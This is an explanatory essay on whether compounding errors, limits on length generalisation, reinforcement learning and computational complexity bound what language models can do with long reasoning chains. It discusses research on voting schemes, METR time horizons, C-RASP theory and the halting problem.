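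A chain of 10,000 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time if the error rate is one in 10,000 steps (p = 0.9999), and less than 0.005 per cent of the time if it is one in 1,000. Training can raise p, but if some fixed risk of error remains at every step, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail. If the argument is right, this is an in-principle limit, because neither more tokens nor better training can remove it.

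### From LeCun's slides to a theorem

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument famous. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* cites a slide deck from a March 2023 debate for it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT that July, LeCun (2023) applied the word "doomed" to autoregressive language models, which produce each token from the ones before it. On his slide, e is the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and (1 − e)ⁿ is the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct. He wrote that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slide doesn't state that errors are independent or mention that a model might correct one.

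LeCun (2024) showed the same slide at Harvard the following March. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still calling the models doomed in September 2025. In the MIT talk, he also objected that these models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. This is the forward-pass limit, which is unrelated to errors.

The slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) for support, which proves two theorems about errors in multi-step tasks. One covers tasks that use the same operation n times independently, such as multiplying a number by each digit of another. If each use goes wrong with probability ε, the errors are independent, and the final combination rarely hides a mistake, then the probability of success falls roughly as (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is LeCun's formula, with n counting steps of a method instead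 of tokens.

The other theorem covers an operation that a model applies again and again to its own last result, and it does allow for recovery. Suppose that after a wrong result, the next step returns to the right track with probability at most c. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

> sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers results that were right and stay right, and the second covers results that were wrong and become right. As n grows, the bound approaches c / (c + ε) instead of zero. With a 1 per cent error rate, the limit is about 1 per cent if the recovery rate is 1 in 10,000, and 91 per cent if the recovery rate is 10 per cent.

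Dziri and colleagues argue that c is normally far smaller than ε, because a wrong input seldom leads to the right output by luck. That is reasonable for a step that uses only the previous result. But a model that writes a chain of thought can also reread the question and all its earlier steps, so it need not rely on luck to recover. Opus and Lawsen raised a similar objection, that the argument assumes models cannot recognise and adapt to their own limitations. However, their evidence was a model that stopped early to keep its answer short, which is not an example of correcting an error.

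A wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer, either. Dziri and colleagues looked at a model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications and found at least one error in the written steps of 82.3 per cent of them. They interpret this as a sign that the model had memorised results rather than repaired its mistakes.

### What the formula assumes

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether its assumptions fit trained systems, especially those that work with a verifier. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant and that the system never recovers from an error.

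Let e be the chance of a first mistake at a step when every earlier step was right. The chance that a single chain of n steps has no mistakes is then (1 − e)^n, even if errors aren't independent, provided e is the same at every step and for every problem. Suppose one problem in ten has a 10 per cent error rate per step and the others have none. The average error rate is 1 per cent, for which the formula gives almost no successes over 1,000 steps, yet 90 per cent of the problems come out right.

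### Does the error rate stay constant?

To measure how errors build up, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought.

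All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn would take 69 turns before it was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

Accuracy per turn dropped as the conversation went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers replaced the models' past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but also did worse after a history with errors. For such models, p^T is too optimistic because one mistake makes the next more likely.

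When the Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Accuracy here means adding the new number correctly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right, so a model could be accurate without correcting an earlier error. The researchers also told models to recheck the total at every turn. The Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns but filled their context windows sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

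The formula can also be turned around to give the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate s:

> T = ln s / ln p

A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a chain of 69 steps. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99 per cent, 6,931. An improvement that barely changes the score on a test of single steps can therefore let a model complete a chain ten times longer at the same success rate.

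The researchers measured how many numbers reasoning models could add in a single response with at least 80 per cent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. These models came out within months of each other in 2025, so a ceiling calculated from one model's error rate is a poor guide to the next model's ceiling.

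### What voting and checking can do

Reducing the error rate is one way to make chains longer, and correcting errors is another. Take a 1 per cent error rate and 1,000 steps. With one attempt at each step, the whole chain succeeds about 0.004 per cent of the time. Now let the system make three independent attempts at each step and keep the majority answer. A step can fail only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens with probability

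> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, and the chain succeeds about 74 per cent of the time. Five attempts per step raise the success rate to 99 per cent.

Errors that all the attempts share undo much of this gain. Suppose that every attempt gives the same wrong answer on an average of one step in 1,000, while the other errors are still independent and the total error rate is still 1 per cent.

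| Attempts per step | All errors independent | One step in 1,000 is a trap | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Unlimited | Almost 100% | 37% | 0.004% |

Here only a tenth of the errors are shared, but no amount of voting gets the success rate above 37 per cent.

A checker that reliably recognises wrong steps is more powerful than a vote. The system can repeat each step until it passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average if each attempt is correct with probability p. At 99 per cent accuracy, 1,000 steps take about 1,010 attempts, and at 50 per cent they take about 2,000. A mistake uses extra tokens but doesn't spoil the answer. If the model always gets a step wrong, the system gets stuck, but it doesn't return a false result. Lean can check formal proofs this way, but many other tasks have no such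 checker.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single wrong move. Each request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. A program outside the model collected answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other, then used that answer in the requests for the next move.

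If one attempt is right with probability p and all wrong attempts agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

> 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For responses of ordinary length, the error rate was of the order of one in 1,000, so a single attempt at each move would have produced about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the whole solution should be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for T steps grows as T log T. However, each vote must cover a single move. If each request covers many moves, the full sequences rarely match, and the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per request.

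The calculation also depends on errors being independent, which Meyerson and colleagues tested. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times. In the full solution, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time. The program discarded responses that were too long or had the wrong format, which removed many of the cases where the first two votes were both wrong.

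The result disproves the idea that errors must make any language model system fail after a few hundred steps. It shows less about what a model can do alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task in advance. The Tower of Hanoi also suits this approach unusually well, since a model needs only the current position and the previous move to choose the next one. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into such small steps.

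In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, voting on single turns improved Gemma 3's results only marginally, probably because all the attempts in a turn read the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues instead included only a short description of the position in each request.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Pushkin and Abbé tested the same kind of voting on Checker Jumping, where it failed. o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every move in the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, but it exceeded 50 per cent on the few hard moves in Checker Jumping. Many of these errors came from writing down the new position rather than choosing the move. For example, when a move added a red checker to a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

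Voting makes the right answer even less likely on such moves. If the right answer gets 40 per cent of the votes and a single wrong answer gets 60, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2 per cent of the time. Later requests cannot correct the mistake, because they contain the faulty position but not how it arose. Separating the steps protects each one from earlier mistakes in the text, but it also removes the information a model would need to discover a mistake.

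Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, restores some of that information. It first samples several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model generate the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the move already made, and continues until one candidate for the next move leads by three votes. The table gives success rates over 50 runs.

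| Model | Checkers a side | Moves | One attempt per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
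| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers a side but never solved the shorter one with 15. A formula in which success depends only on the number of steps cannot produce that pattern. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong.

The model could get even those moves right. On the hardest move with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when its response began with that move, and every time when its response began two moves earlier. The hard moves also differed between models, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the errors, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

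The extra reliability takes many more tokens. With 13 checkers a side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini, or roughly 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per solution for voting alone.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

Few practical tasks require hundreds of perfect steps, and agents can often test their work and fix it. The research organisation METR measures how long a task agents can complete, judging length by the time a human expert takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks to estimate each agent's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which it is expected to succeed 50 and 80 per cent of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks range from small computer operations to machine learning research engineering, and each model attempts a task about eight times.

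The horizon depends heavily on the reliability level. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of work, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of just over two and a half hours and a 99 per cent horizon of seven minutes. Someone who wants to delegate a full day's work and someone who needs the work to be right almost every time could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same measurement.

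METR found in early 2025 that the 50 per cent horizon was doubling about every seven months. If each agent's risk of failure is constant from minute to minute, that risk was halving from one generation of agents to the next at the same rate. The trend has since become harder to follow because the tests are too short. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", so the set can no longer show the task length at which the strongest agents begin to fail.

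The UK's AI Security Institute measured longer horizons when agents had larger token budgets, which is harder to reconcile with LeCun's formula. Part of the gain came from letting agents finish their tasks. But if every token carried a fixed risk of an irreparable error, agents that wrote many millions of tokens would almost never succeed.

### When the formula still holds

Error accumulation is not an in-principle limit on language models, because a system built on a small language model made over a million moves without a mistake. For any given model, it is mainly a learned-behaviour limit, since training determines how often the model makes errors and how often it corrects them. Voting and checking can turn part of this limit into a token-budget limit, because they use more tokens to reduce errors. LEAD, for example, used 7 million tokens for 195 moves.

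The original conclusion follows if nothing corrects the errors and the error rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer. It would then apply equally to a person or an ordinary computer. A fixed amount of correction only postpones the failure. Three votes per step give 74 per cent success over 1,000 steps but only 5 per cent over 10,000, so the number of votes per step has to grow with the length of the task, though slowly. If all attempts share an error and no checker catches it, the formula still holds, with the rate of shared errors in place of e. It also holds for actions that an agent cannot undo, such as sending a payment, unless something checks them first.

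LeCun said the problem needs "a major redesign", and whether he was right depends on what counts as one. Meyerson and colleagues left the model unchanged and put a voting program around it. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, like the models on LeCun's slide, but are trained differently. When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering in the running-total task, they no longer made more errors after earlier mistakes.

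## Can training teach a model to reason for longer than its examples?

The Qwen3 reasoning models learned in training to keep adding correctly after a mistake, but no training set contains reasoning chains of every length. Training may fail to find weights that a proof shows exist, and weights that work on short problems may not work on long ones.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues constructed a task that is hard to learn even though suitable weights exist. The input lists the links between 2n points, which form either one ring or two rings of n points each. The model must say whether two marked points are on the same ring. With a chain of thought and the right weights, a transformer can follow the links and write down each point it passes. But when they trained transformers with 10 to 85 million parameters to answer directly, without a chain of thought,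 the training time rose steeply with n. The smallest model had not learned the task for n = 7 after 100,000 training steps.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that slightly reduce the error. Here any n − 1 links look statistically the same whether there is one ring or two, so small groups of links don't indicate how the first steps should change the weights. Abbe and colleagues proved, under some technical assumptions, that gradient descent fails on a version with one ring or three. They extended the proof to models that can write intermediate tokens but get no guidance on what to write. Such tasks became learnable when the training examples included suitable intermediate steps.

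Even then, a model may fail on longer problems. Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs or chains longer than any in training, and it varies a great deal, even within one task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models with up to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, however, models could add 60-digit ones, and adding data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

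### A learner that generalises by counting

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Oliver Kraus, Yash Sarrof and colleagues, asks which problems a chain of thought can solve if it also has to length-generalise. The paper considers an idealised learner that, for each length n, receives every correct chain of up to n tokens and picks a transformer that continues all of them correctly, preferring simple ones. In these transformers, the effect of one position on another may depend on the distance between them but not on their absolute positions, and any effect of distance must vanish beyond some range. The learner generalises if, once n is large enough, the transformer it picks also continues much longer chains correctly. The tester sets how much longer, as a function of n.

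This learner generalises on tasks that can be written as programs in C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add and compare such counts, and (in the version used here) look a fixed distance back. For example, it can check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. But it cannot work through a list of arbitrary length by fetching item 1, then item 2, and so on. In experiments, trained transformers have tended to generalise on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on others.

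Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate a chain of thought for a yes-or-no task, the task is in TC0, however long the chain is. Requiring the model to generalise therefore narrows the guarantee from tasks solvable in polynomial time to tasks within TC0, the class that already limits a single forward pass.

The proof works because the chain can draw on the input only through a fixed number of counts. Suppose there are three counts and the input has 1,000 tokens. Each count is at most 1,000, so there are about a billion possible combinations, or roughly n³ for an input of length n. A shallow circuit can compute the counts and then find the combination in a table that holds the answer the chain would eventually reach. The chain might run for a million tokens, but the table needs only one entry per combination. (The full proof also includes the counts at the last few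 positions, which adds a fixed number of values.)

If TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised learner cannot fully generalise on the five-cup task with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position. This result guarantees failure only for some choice of test length, which may grow extremely fast with the training length, so a model trained on 30 moves might still handle 60, or 3,000.

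The theorem doesn't restrict lengths within the training range either, so a developer who needs chains of 10,000 tokens can train on chains of that length. Unlike the idealised learner, real training uses only a sample of the possible chains and may produce different weights. Changing the position encoding can also remove the barrier. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that C-RASP chains can carry out any computation if the model uses a special encoding of relative positions, though Kraus and colleagues point out that nobody has yet trained language models with it.

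The theorem also does not cover tools or external memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes a Mamba model, a type of network that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of rereading all earlier tokens. The model learned to add numbers of up to 5 digits by moving pointers through an external memory, and could then add 1,000-digit numbers.

### Signposts and records of change

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that prevent generalisation. The first is copying long strings that contain repetitions. When a stretch of text occurs twice, a model that finds its place by looking at the surrounding tokens can't determine which copy it has reached. The second is finding the latest value of a variable that has changed several times. If a chain records that a variable became 1, then 0, then 1, counting the entries shows how often each value occurred but not which came last.

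To solve the copying problem, they give every place in the input its own label, called a signpost token. The model then only has to check whether two labels match or are neighbours. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) had already extended C-RASP with such comparisons and proved that the corresponding idealised learner generalises. Longer problems need more labels, but a real model's context window is limited, and half as many labels as the window has positions are enough. During training, the numbering starts at a random point, so the examples also include labels that would otherwise appear only in long problems.

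For the latest value, the chain records each change with both the old and the new value. Suppose a cell starts with A, and the chain records A→B, B→A and A→C. The current value is the one with a balance of 1:

| Value | At the start | Changes into it | Changes out of it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The order of the entries no longer matters, so a counting program can find the current value. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both devices, a chain can simulate any Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) and still length-generalise under the idealised learner. Simulating each step of a machine with a single memory tape takes four tokens.

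They then trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 steps or symbols and tested them on up to 60. One task was to decide whether a string contains an even (E) or odd (O) number of ones. For 0010100, an ordinary chain is E, E, O, O, E, E, E, with one letter for each bit, so the model has to find the next unread bit at every step. A chain that records only changes is E, O, E. To write it, the model alternates letters until there is one more letter than there are ones in the string, which it can check by counting. Models trained on ordinary chains failed on longer strings, while those trained on chains of changes generalised to twice the training length.

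On the five-cup task, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length. Adding a record of changes improved performance further. Signposts also helped with evaluating logical formulas. Kraus and colleagues reported the three best training runs for each format, which they selected using validation problems that included the longer lengths. The results therefore show that training can find a solution that generalises, but not that it usually does.

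The devices also helped existing models without further training. When the prompt's five worked examples used numbers as signposts, three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generally did better on the cups and on logical formulas, especially on longer problems. Without a chain of thought, the same models had trouble naming the final values of variables after many lines of code. Adding comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" made them much more accurate, even though the code already implied everything in the comments.

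### How the task affects generalisation

Kraus and colleagues' learner chooses among transformers without a training process. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient descent in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, using a one-layer transformer with no position encoding. Each problem is a chain of equations, such as "x₁ is x₀ after move g₁" and "x₂ is x₁ after move g₂", and the model writes the value of each variable in turn. To find the next value, it has to attend to the right equation and the previous result.

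How far the model generalises depends on the kind of move. On a dial, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. If the model attends to the wrong equation, it usually gets the wrong result, so it learns to focus sharply on the right one. Huang and colleagues proved that in this case, training on one and two moves is enough for the model to solve much longer chains. In their experiment with a six-position dial, a model trained on 5 moves was almost perfect at 160.

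The other task is to follow one cup while arbitrary shuffles rearrange all five. Of the 120 shuffles, 24 move the cup from a given place to another given place, so about one wrong equation in five leads to the right result. Training can therefore reach a low error while the model's attention is still partly on irrelevant equations. A longer list has more irrelevant equations, which draw attention away from the right one. The proof guarantees generalisation only to a fixed multiple of the training length. By the same reasoning, a chain that names the order of all five cups should generalise better, because only one shuffle leads from any full order to any other. The experiments did not include this version.

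Self-training can extend the shorter range. A model that has learned to solve 5-move problems writes chains for 10-move problems, trains on them, then writes chains for 20, and so on. Huang and colleagues proved that each round can double the length the model solves. After training on its own chains of up to 40 moves, their model was almost perfect at 160 moves. The method requires the model's chains to be right at twice the length it has trained on, since otherwise it would train on its own mistakes.

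It also requires a new variable name for every step. Kraus and colleagues note that these names play the same role as signposts, and the vocabulary again grows with the length. The positive result is therefore consistent with their theorem for a fixed vocabulary. The result shows that gradient descent can learn a task that is probably outside TC0, at least for a very small transformer whose attention weights are trained in a separate stage from its other weights.

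### Can anyone calculate a safe training length?

If developers knew how long the training examples had to be, they could train up to that length and rely on the model beyond it. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate this length for every C-RASP program, even for a perfect learner that receives every example up to that length. The result applies to transformers with two or more layers.

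The proof starts from an equation with whole-number unknowns, such as x · y = z + 3. Yang and colleagues showed how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. The numbers of x's, y's and z's in an accepted string are the solution. This program therefore behaves differently from one that rejects every string exactly when the equation has a solution, though perhaps only on very long strings. A safe training length would have to include at least one of those strings, because otherwise the two programs would agree on every training example. Anyone who could calculate that length could then find out whether the equation has a solution by trying every string up to it. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all equations.

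The proof relies on programs built for the purpose, so it does not show that ordinary tasks need enormous examples. For transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, Yang and colleagues found a safe length that can be calculated. This length is exponential in the size of the shortest program for the task, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed is also exponential in that size, an exponential improvement on the earlier bound.

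*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad for useful guarantees and theorists should focus on the smaller class of tasks that fixed-precision transformers can express. Trained transformers generalise well on that class. But nobody knows the size of the shortest program for a task such as proving theorems, so developers still have to test long reasoning chains directly.

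### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reasoning models also train on chains they write themselves. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claimed that this only makes the model use its existing abilities more often. If so, the abilities of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) limit those of the reasoning model.

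They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 1 per cent chance per attempt becomes a 92 per cent chance over 256 attempts. The measure can rank two models differently depending on k, as an invented example with two problems shows:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
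|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

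With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for the hardest GSM8K maths problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one correct chain for 24 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests. Their evidence that the base model would readily produce the trained model's chains is weaker, because it comes from two competition problems.

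Several later studies support the claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning, alongside a much larger gain from better formatting. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training mostly amplifies ways of reasoning that become dominant very early in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes which outputs the model produces but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

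*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the fall in pass@256 differently. Training usually makes about 8 attempts at each problem. If just one is right, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 for that problem at almost exactly 100 per cent. More training on the problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth rounds of training, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

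The overall fall can therefore hide new successes. Early in training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A model can learn from such failures if training makes the wrong answers less likely.

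Many training methods score each attempt relative to the average for the same problem, so if every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by first training the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, then continuing with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This only partly contradicts Yue and colleagues, who had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning chains extends what a model can solve.

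Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. If training raises its success rate to 1 in 100, the problem will probably count as newly solvable, even though the model could solve it before training.

The distinction between learning new abilities and sharpening existing ones blurs on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new composite abilities out of sub-tasks the model already solves. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, and training raises the accuracy of each step from 90 to 99 per cent. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the base model has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem even once in 256 attempts, while the trained model has a 37 per cent chance on its first attempt.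 Training has made the problem solvable in practice, even though the base model could already do each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes current opinion in compatible terms, saying that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may add new behaviour on problems at the edge of its abilities.

Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time. They left open whether more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggested that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might help.

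## What can no system do, however it is trained and however long it runs?

Better training can raise a learned-behaviour limit, but not a limit that follows from the task itself. Such limits come from the length of the answer, the time it takes to find one, the lack of any general method, or the size of the memory. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists several tasks that illustrate the first three.

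| Task | What a general method needs | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet | At least about 2ⁿ steps | None |
| Decide statements about adding and comparing whole numbers (Presburger arithmetic) | At least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps on the hardest statements, for some constant c > 0 | None |
| Find out whether some of n given numbers add up to a given total | More than polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
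| Decide whether a logical formula can be made true (satisfiability) | More than polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
| Decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another | No general method exists | None |

### Answers too long to write

A two-letter alphabet gives eight strings of three letters. It gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 letters, and a system that wrote a billion strings per second would need about 40 trillion years to list them all. No method can avoid this, because the writing alone takes that long. The list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi grows in the same way as disks are added.

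This limit applies equally to people writing by hand and to programs. It also depends on the form of the answer, because a few lines of code can describe the whole list of strings, and anyone can work out the string at a given position without writing out the earlier ones.

### Problems that need a given amount of time

Some problems have one-word answers that take a very long time to find. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees such problems for any reasonable time limit, for example n⁶ steps on an input of length n. The proof builds a program D that takes the text of another program M as its input. D runs M on M's own text for n⁶ steps and then gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n⁶ steps can agree with D on every input, because D contradicts it on its own text. D does finish, though it takes slightly more than n⁶ steps because running another program involves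 some overhead. (The full proof adds some padding so that this overhead cannot spoil the contradiction.)

A computer can simulate a transformer, so a short chain of thought for D's task would give a program that solves the task faster than any program can. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate the shortest possible chain by dividing the required time by n², the time for one forward pass over n tokens. If the task requires n⁶ steps, this gives n⁴ tokens. But each pass takes longer as the chain grows, and their estimate does not include this increase. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, which takes about t² + n² steps for t tokens, gives a safer bound of about n³ tokens. By either method, the hardest statements of Presburger arithmetic need chains whose length grows doubly exponentially.

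D's task is artificial, and there are few natural examples. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that, for specific problems in polynomial time, theorists have proven almost no lower bounds on running time large enough to remain informative after division by n². The argument therefore gives no useful minimum for a task such as finding a route through a graph.

### Hard in the worst case, often solvable in practice

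For NP-hard problems such as satisfiability, Tomlinson and colleagues note that no chain of polynomial length can work on every input unless P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) describes exhilaration and dread at the prospect that AI might settle it, since much of modern encryption relies on certain problems being hard. A proof that P differs from NP would show that chains of polynomial length are not enough for satisfiability, but not that exponentially long chains are needed.

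A limit on the hardest inputs is also weak evidence about the inputs people have. A Ukrainian news article from October 2026, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"), uses the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, as an example of a barrier for AI. According to the article, 20 cities take a computer 77 years and 30 cities take 8.4 quadrillion years. These are the times for trying every route at about a billion routes per second. Trying every route is unnecessary, because a method from 1962 keeps only the shortest way to reach each city through each possible set of earlier cities, and takes about n² · 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

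| Cities | Trying every route | The 1962 method, at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77 years | Under half a second |
| 30 | 8.4 quadrillion years | About 16 minutes |

The 1962 method still takes exponential time. Modern solvers can handle much larger problems by proving that whole groups of routes cannot contain the shortest one. In 2006, the solver Concorde found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. Concorde would surely take impractically long on some much smaller sets of cities, but those are not the sets that delivery companies or chip designers need to solve.

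Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) says that tools can now often solve, or closely approximate, practical cases of satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem and similar tasks. A proof that a problem is NP-complete used to be a reason to give up, but the post says it is now "a starting point to try other approaches". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains how individual cases can be easy. If every clause of a logical formula contains only two variables, a fast method always works. Anyone who claims that a language model cannot solve a particular scheduling problem therefore has to show that this problem is hard, not just that it belongs to a hard class.

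### Questions with no general method

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. We could then build a new program that takes the text of any program M and uses H to check whether M stops when run on its own text. The new program loops forever if M would stop, and stops if M wouldn't. Given its own text, the new program would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist.

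A trained language model that runs on a computer is a program, so it cannot be H, however many tokens it writes. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model that answers every such question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would turn it into H.

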